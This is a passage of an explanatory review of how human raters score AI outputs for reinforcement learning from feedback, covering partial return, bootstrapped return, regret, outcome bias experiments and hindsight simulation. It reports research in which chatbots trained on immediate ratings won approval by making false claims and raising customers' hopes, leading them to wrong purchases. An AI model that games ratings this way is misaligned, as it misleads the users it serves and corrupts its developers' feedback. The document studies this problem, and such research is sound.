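*How Do People Use Star Rating Distributions?* (Yu, Landy and Goldstone, 2022) describes a 1998 study by Patricia West and Susan Broniarczyk in which consumers compared critics' average rating with their own expectations. When the average was lower than they expected, consumers preferred a product that critics disagreed about, since it might still exceed their expectations. When the average was higher, they preferred a product that critics agreed on. But these consumers were deciding what to try, not scoring something they had used.

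None of this is direct evidence about how people score AI outputs, and the effect could be the opposite. A rater who believes an answer comes from a famous model may read it more charitably and give it a higher score. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same answers and telling one group that a strong system wrote them and the other that a weak system did. Expectation disconfirmation predicts lower scores from the first group, while charitable reading predicts higher ones.

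### Judging a segment by where it leads

When a rater sees only part of what an agent does, the score can depend on what the rater expects to happen next. If a chatbot replies to a request with a clarifying question, the user has gained nothing yet, but the rater may expect a better answer to follow. Partial return does not include that expectation.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a rating model based on the bootstrapped return:

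bootstrapped return = sum of rewards in the segment + V(final state)

V is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, and it may be wrong. The probability of choosing a segment follows the same Boltzmann curve as before, with bootstrapped return in place of partial return.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. A short segment takes it to the left edge of a grid, and a longer one makes progress by the ordinary route. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the longer segment. Another rater may prefer the shorter one, believing that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right.

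The same difference in beliefs would matter in the earlier seven-square grid, where a rater chooses between a robot that moves right twice, towards the goal, and one that moves left twice, to the first square.

| What the rater believes | Bootstrapped return for moving right | Bootstrapped return for moving left | Predicted choice (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid ends at both edges | −2 − 2 = −4 | −2 − 6 = −8 | Right, 98% of the time |
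| The grid wraps around | −2 − 2 = −4 | −2 − 1 = −3 | Left, 73% of the time |

Both raters want the robot to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. They disagree only about the map.

Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, but the developers have choices from a rater who thinks it does. If they assume partial return, they have to give moves to the left a higher reward to explain these choices. If they use a regret model and assume the rater knows the map, they may also conclude that something on the left is valuable. With bootstrapped return, they fit a reward function and a value function together. The value function can then account for the rater's mistake, leaving a reward of −1 per move. A robot that knows the real map can use that reward function to find the goal.

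Marklund and Van Roy make the same point with an example from chess. A rater may prefer segments in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because this makes winning more likely. The reward function should assign reward to the win, and the value function should reflect the higher chance of winning after the capture.

### When goals and beliefs can be separated

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under certain conditions. They distinguish between people's preferences over segments, which raters can report, and their preferences over complete futures, which express their goals. A complete future is an endless sequence of states and actions, and people may also have preferences between gambles over such futures. The proof rests on two axioms:

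- Some reward function describes the person's goals, in the sense that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected total reward over the long run.
- The person has a fixed picture of how the agent will act after a segment and how the world will respond. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the futures that they imagine following it.

The future the rater imagines can be wrong, but in that future, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state must not depend on where the agent starts. A rater's belief that one wrong turn would trap a robot forever violates this condition.

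The theorem is that if the axioms hold, some pair of reward and value functions explains all the person's preferences between segments through bootstrapped return, and the reward function in every such pair correctly describes the person's goals. Developers therefore do not need to know what the person believes.

When two segments end in the same state, the rater's estimate of what comes next is the same for both, so it cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards within the segments. Comparisons like this show what the rater wants even if we don't know what the rater expects.

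The theorem concerns identifiability, meaning what developers could learn from unlimited data. To see how much data developers might need in practice, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The researchers recovered the same reward function from either rater's choices. They needed about 15,000 choices between segments of three states to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1.

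Learning was slower when the raters' estimates of future reward were larger, and faster when both segments ended in the same state. The simulated raters chose according to bootstrapped return, so the experiment tests the learning method but not whether people judge this way.

Developers who are unsure whether raters use partial return or bootstrapped return are safer assuming bootstrapped return. Partial return is the special case in which V is always zero, so with enough data the developers will still learn the right rewards if raters ignore the future.

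The opposite mistake, assuming partial return when the rater compares bootstrapped returns, can do lasting damage. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state that the rater values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so with a β of 1 the rater chooses the first segment 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, developers who assume partial return will conclude that the first action earns more.

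The theorem's guarantee does not hold if raters use some other rule. For example, if raters judge by regret and have a mistaken map, fitting bootstrapped return may produce the wrong reward function.

### Change in expected return

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe a closely related measure:

change in expected return = sum of rewards in the segment + V\*(final state) − V\*(first state)

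V\* is the value of a state if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. This model assumes that the rater knows how the environment works, whereas bootstrapped return allows any beliefs. It also subtracts the value of the starting state, which cancels out if two segments start in the same state. In that case, a rater with correct value estimates makes the same choices under both models.

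The two models can rank segments differently when the segments start in different states. For example, one robot might start in the sixth square, next to the goal, and move left, while another starts in the first square and moves right. The first robot has the higher bootstrapped return (−3 compared with −6) because it is still closer to the goal. The second has the higher change in expected return (0 compared with −2) because it moved in the right direction. Bootstrapped return suits a rater who judges which robot is in a better position, while change in expected return suits one who judges which robot made better use of its position.

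COACH's advantage is similar. For a single move whose result is certain, it is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, with both values based on what the agent usually does. If a clumsy robot usually needs ten more moves from the third square and eight from the fourth, moving right from the third has an advantage of −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, because the move is better than what this robot usually does. The change in expected return is −1 − 3 + 4 = 0, because the best possible robot would make the same move.

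The change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed when outcomes don't depend on chance. But chance can make a poor decision turn out well, and the two measures may then rank segments differently.

### Do raters look ahead?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using people's choices between one- to two-second video clips. They fitted the reward model assuming that raters look only at partial return, the total reward within a clip. Even so, they noted that the model gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually came before high rewards. Marklund and Van Roy cite this as a sign that people's choices depend partly on rewards they anticipate.

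This is weak evidence about people, because the experiment had no human raters. A program made the choices by always picking the clip with the higher actual reward, and it had no expectations about what would happen next. The anticipation must therefore have come from the training. The reward model may have given some of the credit for a reward to the moments just before it because they often appeared in the same clip.

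For the same reason, it is hard to interpret a remark in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that agents trained on human feedback learned to anticipate rewards in the video games Breakout and Pong. The raters may have looked ahead when making their judgments, or the training may again have produced the anticipation.

The driving game Enduro, in which players score by passing other cars, is a better example. An agent that drives at random rarely passes any, so the score gives it little to learn from. Christiano and colleagues report that human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. In a single training run, an agent that learned from their choices did better than a standard algorithm that learned from the actual score. This is consistent with raters looking ahead, but they may simply have liked fast driving.

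Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence how far people look ahead by changing the question they were asked. Participants first learned the point values in a delivery game, then chose between paths for a vehicle. In one version, tunnels took the vehicle to a random location. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up. Their choices fitted change in expected return slightly better than those of ten people who were asked only which path they preferred, but the difference was not statistically significant.

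In a version without random tunnels, the researchers asked nine people which path had better immediate outcomes. Their choices fitted partial return significantly better than the choices of nine people asked the neutral question, although the effect was small. A question's wording can therefore make raters pay less attention to what happens next, even when they know how many points everything is worth.

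## Scores as judgments of how far an output falls short of the best

Answer D in the earlier table named a country's capital. A rater who compares answers with the best possible one would give D full marks, because nobody could improve on it, while a rater who compares them with what systems usually produce would give it no credit. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the gap between a decision and the best available one the decision's regret. Knox and colleagues proposed regret in 2022 as a model of how people choose between segments, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats it as one of two mainstream models, alongside partial return.

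### Regret for one step and for a segment

The regret of a single step is:

regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is again the value of state s if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward expected if the agent takes action a first and then behaves as well as possible. Regret is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. COACH's advantage has a similar formula with the sign reversed, but it compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour instead of the best behaviour.

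In everyday speech, regret is a feeling about how something turned out. Someone who turns down a bad bet may feel regret on learning that it would have paid off. In the technical sense, that decision has zero regret because it was right given the odds. The model doesn't assume that raters feel anything.

The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps. In the seven-square grid, every move has a reward of −1 and the robot starts in the third square, which has a value of −4. If it moves left, it gets −1 and lands in the second square, which has a value of −5, for a total of −6. The regret is −4 − (−6) = 2, one point for the wasted move and one for the move needed to undo it. A second move left adds another 2, while two moves right have a total regret of 0.

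Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that raters will split evenly. The regret model instead puts the difference in regret, 4, into the Boltzmann formula. When β is 1, this gives a 0.98 probability that raters choose the robot that moves right. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the regret model with a pair of segments that has the same partial returns and regrets.

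When the results of actions are certain, a segment's regret is the drop in expected return over the segment, which is the value of its first state minus the sum of its partial return and the value of its final state. In the earlier example of two cars near a brick wall, suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first car starts out safe, with a value of 0, and ends up where a crash is unavoidable, with a value of −100. Its partial return is 0 because it hasn't crashed yet, but its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts where even the best driver could not avoid a scrape, with a value of −5, and ends up safe, with a value of 0. Its partial return is −5, and its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The first car is therefore 5 points better by partial return but 100 points worse by regret.

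The two models predict the same preferences when both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends, and nothing depends on chance, because the difference in regret then equals the difference in partial return. Their predictions differ mainly for fragments of behaviour, which are what raters usually see.

### What unlimited choices would reveal

In the human studies covered in a later section, regret has generally predicted choices better than partial return. Knox and colleagues also ask which model a developer would want raters to follow. This is a practical question because developers write the instructions and train the raters.

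Their criterion is identifiability. Suppose developers had unlimited data on a rater's choices between all possible pairs of segments of a given length. A rating model is identifiable if every reward function that fits those choices perfectly leads to the same best behaviour as the rewards the rater had in mind, even if the reward values differ.

The regret model meets this criterion. Regret cannot fall below zero, and a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is one of the best available. A reward function that fits the choices perfectly must reproduce the raters' ranking of segments, and the segments at the top of that ranking are exactly those with zero regret. Together, these segments show which actions are best in every state. The proof holds whether or not raters make random errors, as long as they choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time.

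In simulations with limited data, regret still had an advantage. Knox and colleagues generated 100 small delivery tasks and simulated raters who followed each model exactly. Learning from the regret-based choices produced near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size.

### A constant that reverses the goal

The partial return model can fail the same test. Suppose developers add 2 to every reward in the grid, so that each move earns +1 instead of −1. Every two-move segment gains 4, so the difference between any two such segments stays the same, and the model predicts the same choices as before. But the best behaviour is now to avoid the goal and wander forever, because the rewards stop when the robot reaches the goal.

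Under the regret model, the new rewards would make every move into the goal a mistake, so they would predict different choices and could not fit the data.

The constant is harmless if every run has the same number of steps, because it then adds the same total to each run. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often give tasks a fixed length. The constant is also harmless for a chatbot that answers a single question. But if a chatbot earned a reward for each reply in a conversation of variable length, an arbitrary constant could determine whether it learned to prolong conversations or cut them short.

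### Is the gamble worth taking?

In Knox and colleagues' second example, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

Raters who compare outcomes by partial return and never make errors will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Even with unlimited comparisons, we couldn't tell from their choices whether the agent should gamble. Change in expected return has the same weakness, because it also counts the luck of the outcome.

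Random errors would help here. With a β of 0.1, raters choose playing safe over losing 73% of the time. They choose winning over playing safe 75% of the time if the prize is 11, but only 71% if it is 9. Developers could compare these percentages to find out whether the possible win outweighs the possible loss. This works only if the errors follow the Boltzmann curve.

Raters who judge by regret are informative even if they make no errors. If the prize is 11, they prefer the gamble to playing safe, even when they see the gamble lose. If the prize is 9, they prefer playing safe, even when they see the gamble win. The next section discusses whether real raters can ignore luck in this way.

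Comparisons based on partial return can fail to show which behaviour is best, even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 10 or in two steps with a penalty of 4 each. Raters who compare single steps without error will always prefer a step with a penalty of 4 to the step with a penalty of 10. They would make the same choice if the two steps had penalties of 6 each, although the two-step route would then have a total penalty of 12 and be worse.

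Choices between single steps also can't reveal the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. The discount factor doesn't affect a single step's partial return, but changing it can change the best behaviour. It does affect regret, because regret depends on later rewards.

### Can raters recognise the best decision?

These results show what developers could learn if raters judged by regret. The regret model assumes that raters care about the quality of a decision even when luck changes the outcome. Its most demanding assumption is that they can tell good decisions from bad ones. *SP3O* (2026) calls this the model's main assumption and proposes an intermediate model that requires raters to know less.

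Knox and colleagues expect the premise to be less accurate where raters have less expertise. For example, suppose a chess program can sacrifice its queen and be certain to win, or capture a pawn and have a 70% chance of winning. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, the sacrifice has a regret of 0 and the capture a regret of 0.3. A weaker player who misses the point of the sacrifice may think it leaves a 10% chance of winning. Capturing the pawn then looks like the best move to this player, and the sacrifice seems to have a regret of 0.6.

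The player and the program both want to win. But developers who assume that the player understands the position will have to explain the choice another way, perhaps with a reward for keeping the queen. As with the rater who had a mistaken map, switching to bootstrapped return would not reliably fix this. Marklund and Van Roy consider the need for correct beliefs a weakness of the regret model, since one reason to build AI systems is to help people make decisions they can't make well themselves.

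The regret model can be useful even when raters are imperfect. Knox and colleagues designed the game for their human study so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best move from most squares. The regret model still predicted their choices better than the partial return model did. However, these raters had learned how the game worked and what everything in it was worth, so the study provides little evidence about raters who judge a system that knows much more than they do.

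To score a single chatbot answer this way, the rater has to imagine the best possible reply. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city and hard when it asks for a travel plan. In the earlier table, plan C is worth 6.5 and the best possible plan is worth 10. A rater who can't imagine a plan worth more than 7 will think that C falls short by only 0.5, not 3.5, and should score it above A, which falls short by 1. If raters judge by regret, they may therefore give more generous scores on subjects they know little about.

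### The best possible agent or this one?

The regret model also assumes that raters judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question this with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes may prefer the longer one. Their model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces the best possible policy with the policy the rater believes the agent will have after training.

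They tested whether such beliefs affect choices by showing some people a video of a simulated car. One group saw it obey the traffic rules and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the choices they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving did. The difference was small but statistically significant, although neither of these groups differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

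Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters who overestimate an agent, and found that correct beliefs about the agent usually helped, but not always. The agent was trained to cross a grid with cliffs, and some of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it earned an average return of −8.45 with raters who assumed it had perfect control, compared with −7.36 with raters who knew how unreliable it was. When a tenth of its moves were random, assuming perfect control worked better, with a return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

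The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour. This could make their choices more useful for training that agent, but it also moves the baseline from the best possible behaviour towards what the rater has come to expect.

### Learning a policy directly from regret

If choices reveal which actions are best, developers may not need a reward model. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) train the agent's policy directly on people's choices. Their method uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the best policy remains slightly random and gives better actions higher probabilities. In this setting, an action's regret is proportional to the negative logarithm of its probability under the best policy. If the constant of proportionality is 1, an action with a probability of 0.5 has a regret of 0.69, and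 one with a probability of 0.05 has a regret of 3.

Training therefore adjusts the policy until the actions in the chosen segments are more probable than those in the rejected ones. Hejna and colleagues tested this mainly on simulated robot tasks, with choices generated by a program that followed the regret model. Their method took 10.2 hours to learn from images, compared with 16.5 for a method that first learns a reward function, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. Because people didn't make the choices, the results don't show whether people judge by regret.

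Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for training language models on pairwise choices without a separate reward model, is a special case of this approach. It applies when each segment is a single step and both segments start in the same state, as with two answers to the same prompt.

### The four answers under each model

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regret is also the natural way to interpret judgments of language models, because people implicitly compare an answer with better ones they can imagine. The four answers show when this would make a difference. Regret has a minus sign here, so that higher numbers are better under every model:

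| | Random error around worth | Comparison with a typical answer | Shortfall from the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 5 | +1 | −2 |
| C | 6.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score | C | A | D |
| Chance of choosing A over B (β = 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Each model gives the highest score to a different answer, and they differ on how A compares with D. But all three make the same prediction about the choice between A and B.

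Subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the value of the best possible answer, just as it did the value of the typical answer: (u(A) − b) − (u(B) − b) = u(A) − u(B), for any baseline b that the two answers share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove more generally, in *Poolwise*, that adding any number that depends only on the prompt to the rewards of all its answers doesn't change the Boltzmann loss, the ranking of the answers or the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly.

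A rater's mistaken idea of the best answer therefore does no harm in such a comparison, as long as the rater judges the two answers correctly. The baseline would not cancel if the rater held the answers to different standards, for example after learning that one came from a famous model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models on human feedback uses single-step decisions of this kind, where the differences between rating models largely disappear. In 2023, Knox and colleagues pointed out that developers could interpret the reward model's output as an advantage instead of a reward without changing their training code. A later section discusses the problems that confusing the two can cause in longer tasks.

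### What single scores add

Baselines don't cancel when raters score answers to different prompts, and a reward model trained on single scores will learn the baselines too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters when choosing training data, since developers often keep the highest-scoring answers from a large collection. They trained otherwise identical reward models on answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. One version had to match the average rating for each prompt, and another learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

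They then used each model to select the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts. The larger version of the model that had learned only differences was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, putting 76.1% of pairs in the right order compared with 75.3%. But the answers it selected had an average rating about 0.12 points lower.

These ratings came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which about a quarter of the variation in ratings lies between prompts, compared with almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. Nearly equal average ratings across prompts would result if raters compared each answer with a typical answer to the same prompt, but also if the answers to every prompt were about equally good. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the datasets differ in where the answers came from, who rated them and how, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

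### What pairwise choices leave open

Ordinary pairwise choices show which of two answers to a prompt raters prefer and, if the Boltzmann formula holds with a single β, how the gaps between answers compare in size. No matter how many of these choices are collected, they can't show whether either answer is any good, or whether raters had a typical answer, an ideal answer or no baseline in mind.

Even the direction of the gap between two answers is uncertain if raters may favour one by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate an answer's worth from raters' default preferences or from how carefully they compared the answers. When 73% of raters choose A over B, B could still be worth 1 point more if their default preference for A is equivalent to 2 points.

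Comparing answers to different prompts is unusual, but it could help identify the baseline. Researchers could show raters answers A and D with their prompts and ask which better answers its own prompt. With a β of 1, raters would choose A 50% of the time if they judged by worth alone, 88% if they compared each answer with a typical one, and 27% if they compared each with the best possible one.

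## Judging a decision by how it turned out

The regret model assumes that raters can ignore luck when they judge a decision. Psychologists have found that many people don't, even when they know the exact odds. Raters of chatbot answers, though, usually don't find out how the advice turned out, so they have to guess.

### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and learning from results

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, a tendency they called outcome bias. Suppose a surgeon operates knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. If the patient dies, the decision to operate was no less sensible, so someone who rates it lower because of the death shows outcome bias.

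Hindsight bias is a mistake about how likely an outcome was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked how likely that ending would have seemed to people who didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who actually didn't know. After the patient's death, a person with hindsight bias might think that the risk had obviously been far above 8%. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities so that they could test whether outcomes affect ratings even when the odds are not in doubt.

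Learning from results is often reasonable. If we don't know what the surgeon knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon overlooked something. Results can also improve our estimate of the odds for next time, just as drawing a red card tells us something about a deck of unknown composition. Baron and Hershey therefore count an outcome's effect on a person's judgment as bias only if that person already has all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

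### Surgery and roulette

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students were told to rate the quality of thinking behind the decision, but their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

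Students rated successes 0.70 points higher on average across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. They rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

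Medical decisions rarely come with such tidy odds, and participants may have suspected that the physician knew more. Another experiment therefore used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one of them, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his choice from −30 to 30:

| What he chose | What happened | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
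| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 | The gamble would have paid $300 | 9.3 |
| $200 | The gamble would have paid nothing | 15.1 |

Across four such gambles, people rated the decision to gamble an average of 9.9 points higher when the gamble won. The result of a gamble that was turned down also affected ratings. The man who took the $200 received the same money either way, but people thought better of his choice if the gamble would have lost. The average difference was 5.0 points.

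Outcomes also affected whom people trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the composition of the other. The classmate tried each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. Among the students who then changed their minds about letting this classmate decide again, 18 of 19 became more willing after wins, and 20 of 25 became less willing after losses. Some of the losing classmates had decided better than the winners, because they abandoned the unknown deck after it produced a black card, while the winners abandoned it after it produced a red one.

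Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend the useful rule that bad results tend to come from bad decisions. An outcome may also draw people's attention to arguments it supports, such as the risk of death after a patient has died. Participants' ratings of how much each argument mattered supported this second explanation when a physician made the decision about surgery, but not when the patient did.

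### The replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, after registering their main hypotheses and analyses. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

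| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | d | d in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

These effects are large by the usual standards of psychology. The two columns of effect sizes are not strictly comparable because the designs differ. Aiyer and colleagues also made participants answer comprehension questions before rating, including one about whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn extra attention to the result. Because no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

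Participants also rated whether outcomes should count, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was above 4 in every group, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), with d = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

This is very different from the original experiment, where seven of eight students said that outcomes should not count. The online participants answered after rating, so some may have been justifying the ratings they had just given. But if most people sincerely believe that outcomes should count, they are following their own standard when they reward luck. A developer who reads their scores as judgments of the decision alone is then the one making the mistake.

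### An untested command

When chance affects the result, regret depends only on the decision and the odds at the time, while the change in expected return also depends on the agent's luck.

Suppose an agent has to clean up a company's files, and finishing the job is worth 10. It can test its command on a copy first, which costs 1 and prevents any accident. Or it can run the command untested, which works 90% of the time and otherwise deletes important files, for a return of −40. Testing first is worth 9. Running the command untested is worth 5 on average, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Regret again has a minus sign:

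| What the agent does | What happens | Regret (with a minus sign) | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the command first | It works | 0 | 0 |
| Runs it untested | It works | −4 | +1 |
| Runs it untested | It deletes the files | −4 | −49 |

With a β of 1, a rater who judges by regret chooses the agent that tested first 98% of the time, whatever the other agent's outcome. A rater who judges by change in expected return chooses the reckless agent 73% of the time when its untested command succeeds, and almost never when it causes a deletion. Because deletions are rare, this second rater chooses the reckless agent in about 66% of all comparisons. A reward model that scores the command without seeing its result will therefore learn to score skipping the test higher.

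The change in expected return for the untested command averages −4, the same as under regret, so scores could in principle correct the error that choices introduce. To do so, they would have to reflect that the loss from a deletion is 49 times the gain from a success. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rater might give 4 for testing first, 5 for the lucky success and 1 for the deletion. The untested command would then average 4.6, still higher than the score for testing first.

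Real raters probably fall between the two models. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, results shifted people's ratings but didn't determine them. Neither model explains why people cared about the gamble the man turned down, since his decision and his $200 were the same in both versions. That effect is closer to regret in the everyday sense.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. They think a measure equivalent to change in expected return better fits raters who judge outcomes. Their human data came from a task without chance, so it can't show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. They also note that partial return always assumes people judge outcomes, so a winning lottery ticket counts as a good purchase.

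### Ratings given before anything has happened

A person who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the answer before the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings encourages chatbots to raise false hopes. How good the advice is depends on what the user does with it and what happens next. A rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the prediction depends partly on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

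Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge a conversation. A language model plays the user and acts on the chatbot's advice, and a simulator produces the result. The simulator may be inaccurate, but if it never sees the conversation, the chatbot cannot make the result look better just by describing it favorably.

Liang and colleagues also prove that showing raters more of the future brings their choices closer to those of someone who sees all of it. If raters see N steps, the part they miss can change the comparison by at most γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, this limit falls from 9 when N is 0 to about 1.1 when N is 20. The proof assumes that raters apply the Boltzmann formula to the rewards that actually follow, so it does not address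 removing luck from their judgments.

The main experiments used a simulated shop with three versions of a product. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it because only the chatbot could see the specifications. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer, the simulator and the rater. The researchers scored each purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

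One chatbot, trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. A second version learned from ratings given after the simulated customer found out whether the product had the required feature. Its satisfaction score was lower, at 0.41, but its purchase score was higher, at 0.18. Purchases still scored 0.12 when the small model behind the chatbot also served as the simulator, so the method did not depend on a very accurate simulator.

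Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in these two ways, half using each. They asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
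|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returns) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed between the chatbots, although one led many people to buy the wrong product. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious failures. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied the training judgments, though in a separate check that model agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. Outcomes in the shop were also unusually easy to judge, because the researchers gave each customer a single requirement that the product either met or didn't.

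There is less evidence from everyday use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their chatbot conversations, then rated them again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. In 71 pairs of ratings, trust fell 32 times and rose 8 times. Trust was the only one of the five qualities tested that changed significantly (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence from so few people. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

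In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might be losing touch with reality or with their own values. In user feedback, conversations with these signs had a higher than usual share of thumbs-up ratings. The researchers also found that some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs. These were not necessarily the same users, so the study doesn't show how often approval turns into regret.

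### When does seeing the outcome help?

Outcomes improved the judgments of the shop's customers but distorted those of Baron and Hershey's participants. The main difference is that only the customers learned something new about what they were judging. The shop's chatbot had access to each product's specifications, so a customer who received a television without 8K resolution learned that the chatbot had made a false claim. The participants learned nothing new about the physician's decision from the patient's death, because they already knew the odds.

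Even in the shop, rating by outcome could reward luck. Suppose the specifications don't mention the resolution and the chatbot promises 8K anyway. If the television turns out to be 8K, the customer will be as pleased as if the specifications had listed it. A chatbot that said the resolution was unknown might have lost the sale and received a lower rating.

Showing raters more outcomes would help with this. A rater who sees the untested command run 100 times, with about ten deletions, will find it harder to mistake luck for skill. Nobody can do that with a company's real files, but a simulator would work if its odds of deletion were roughly right. If the command never deleted anything in the simulator, the agent would learn that testing is a waste of time.

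The rater also needs to see what the user missed. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A rater who learns only that the dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to lower the score for the extra $180.

In everyday use, it may also be unclear whether the advice caused the outcome. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study used a chatbot's travel plan to choose sights and hotels but changed the schedule and checked other services. If that trip had gone badly, a low rating for the chatbot might have reflected advice from another source.

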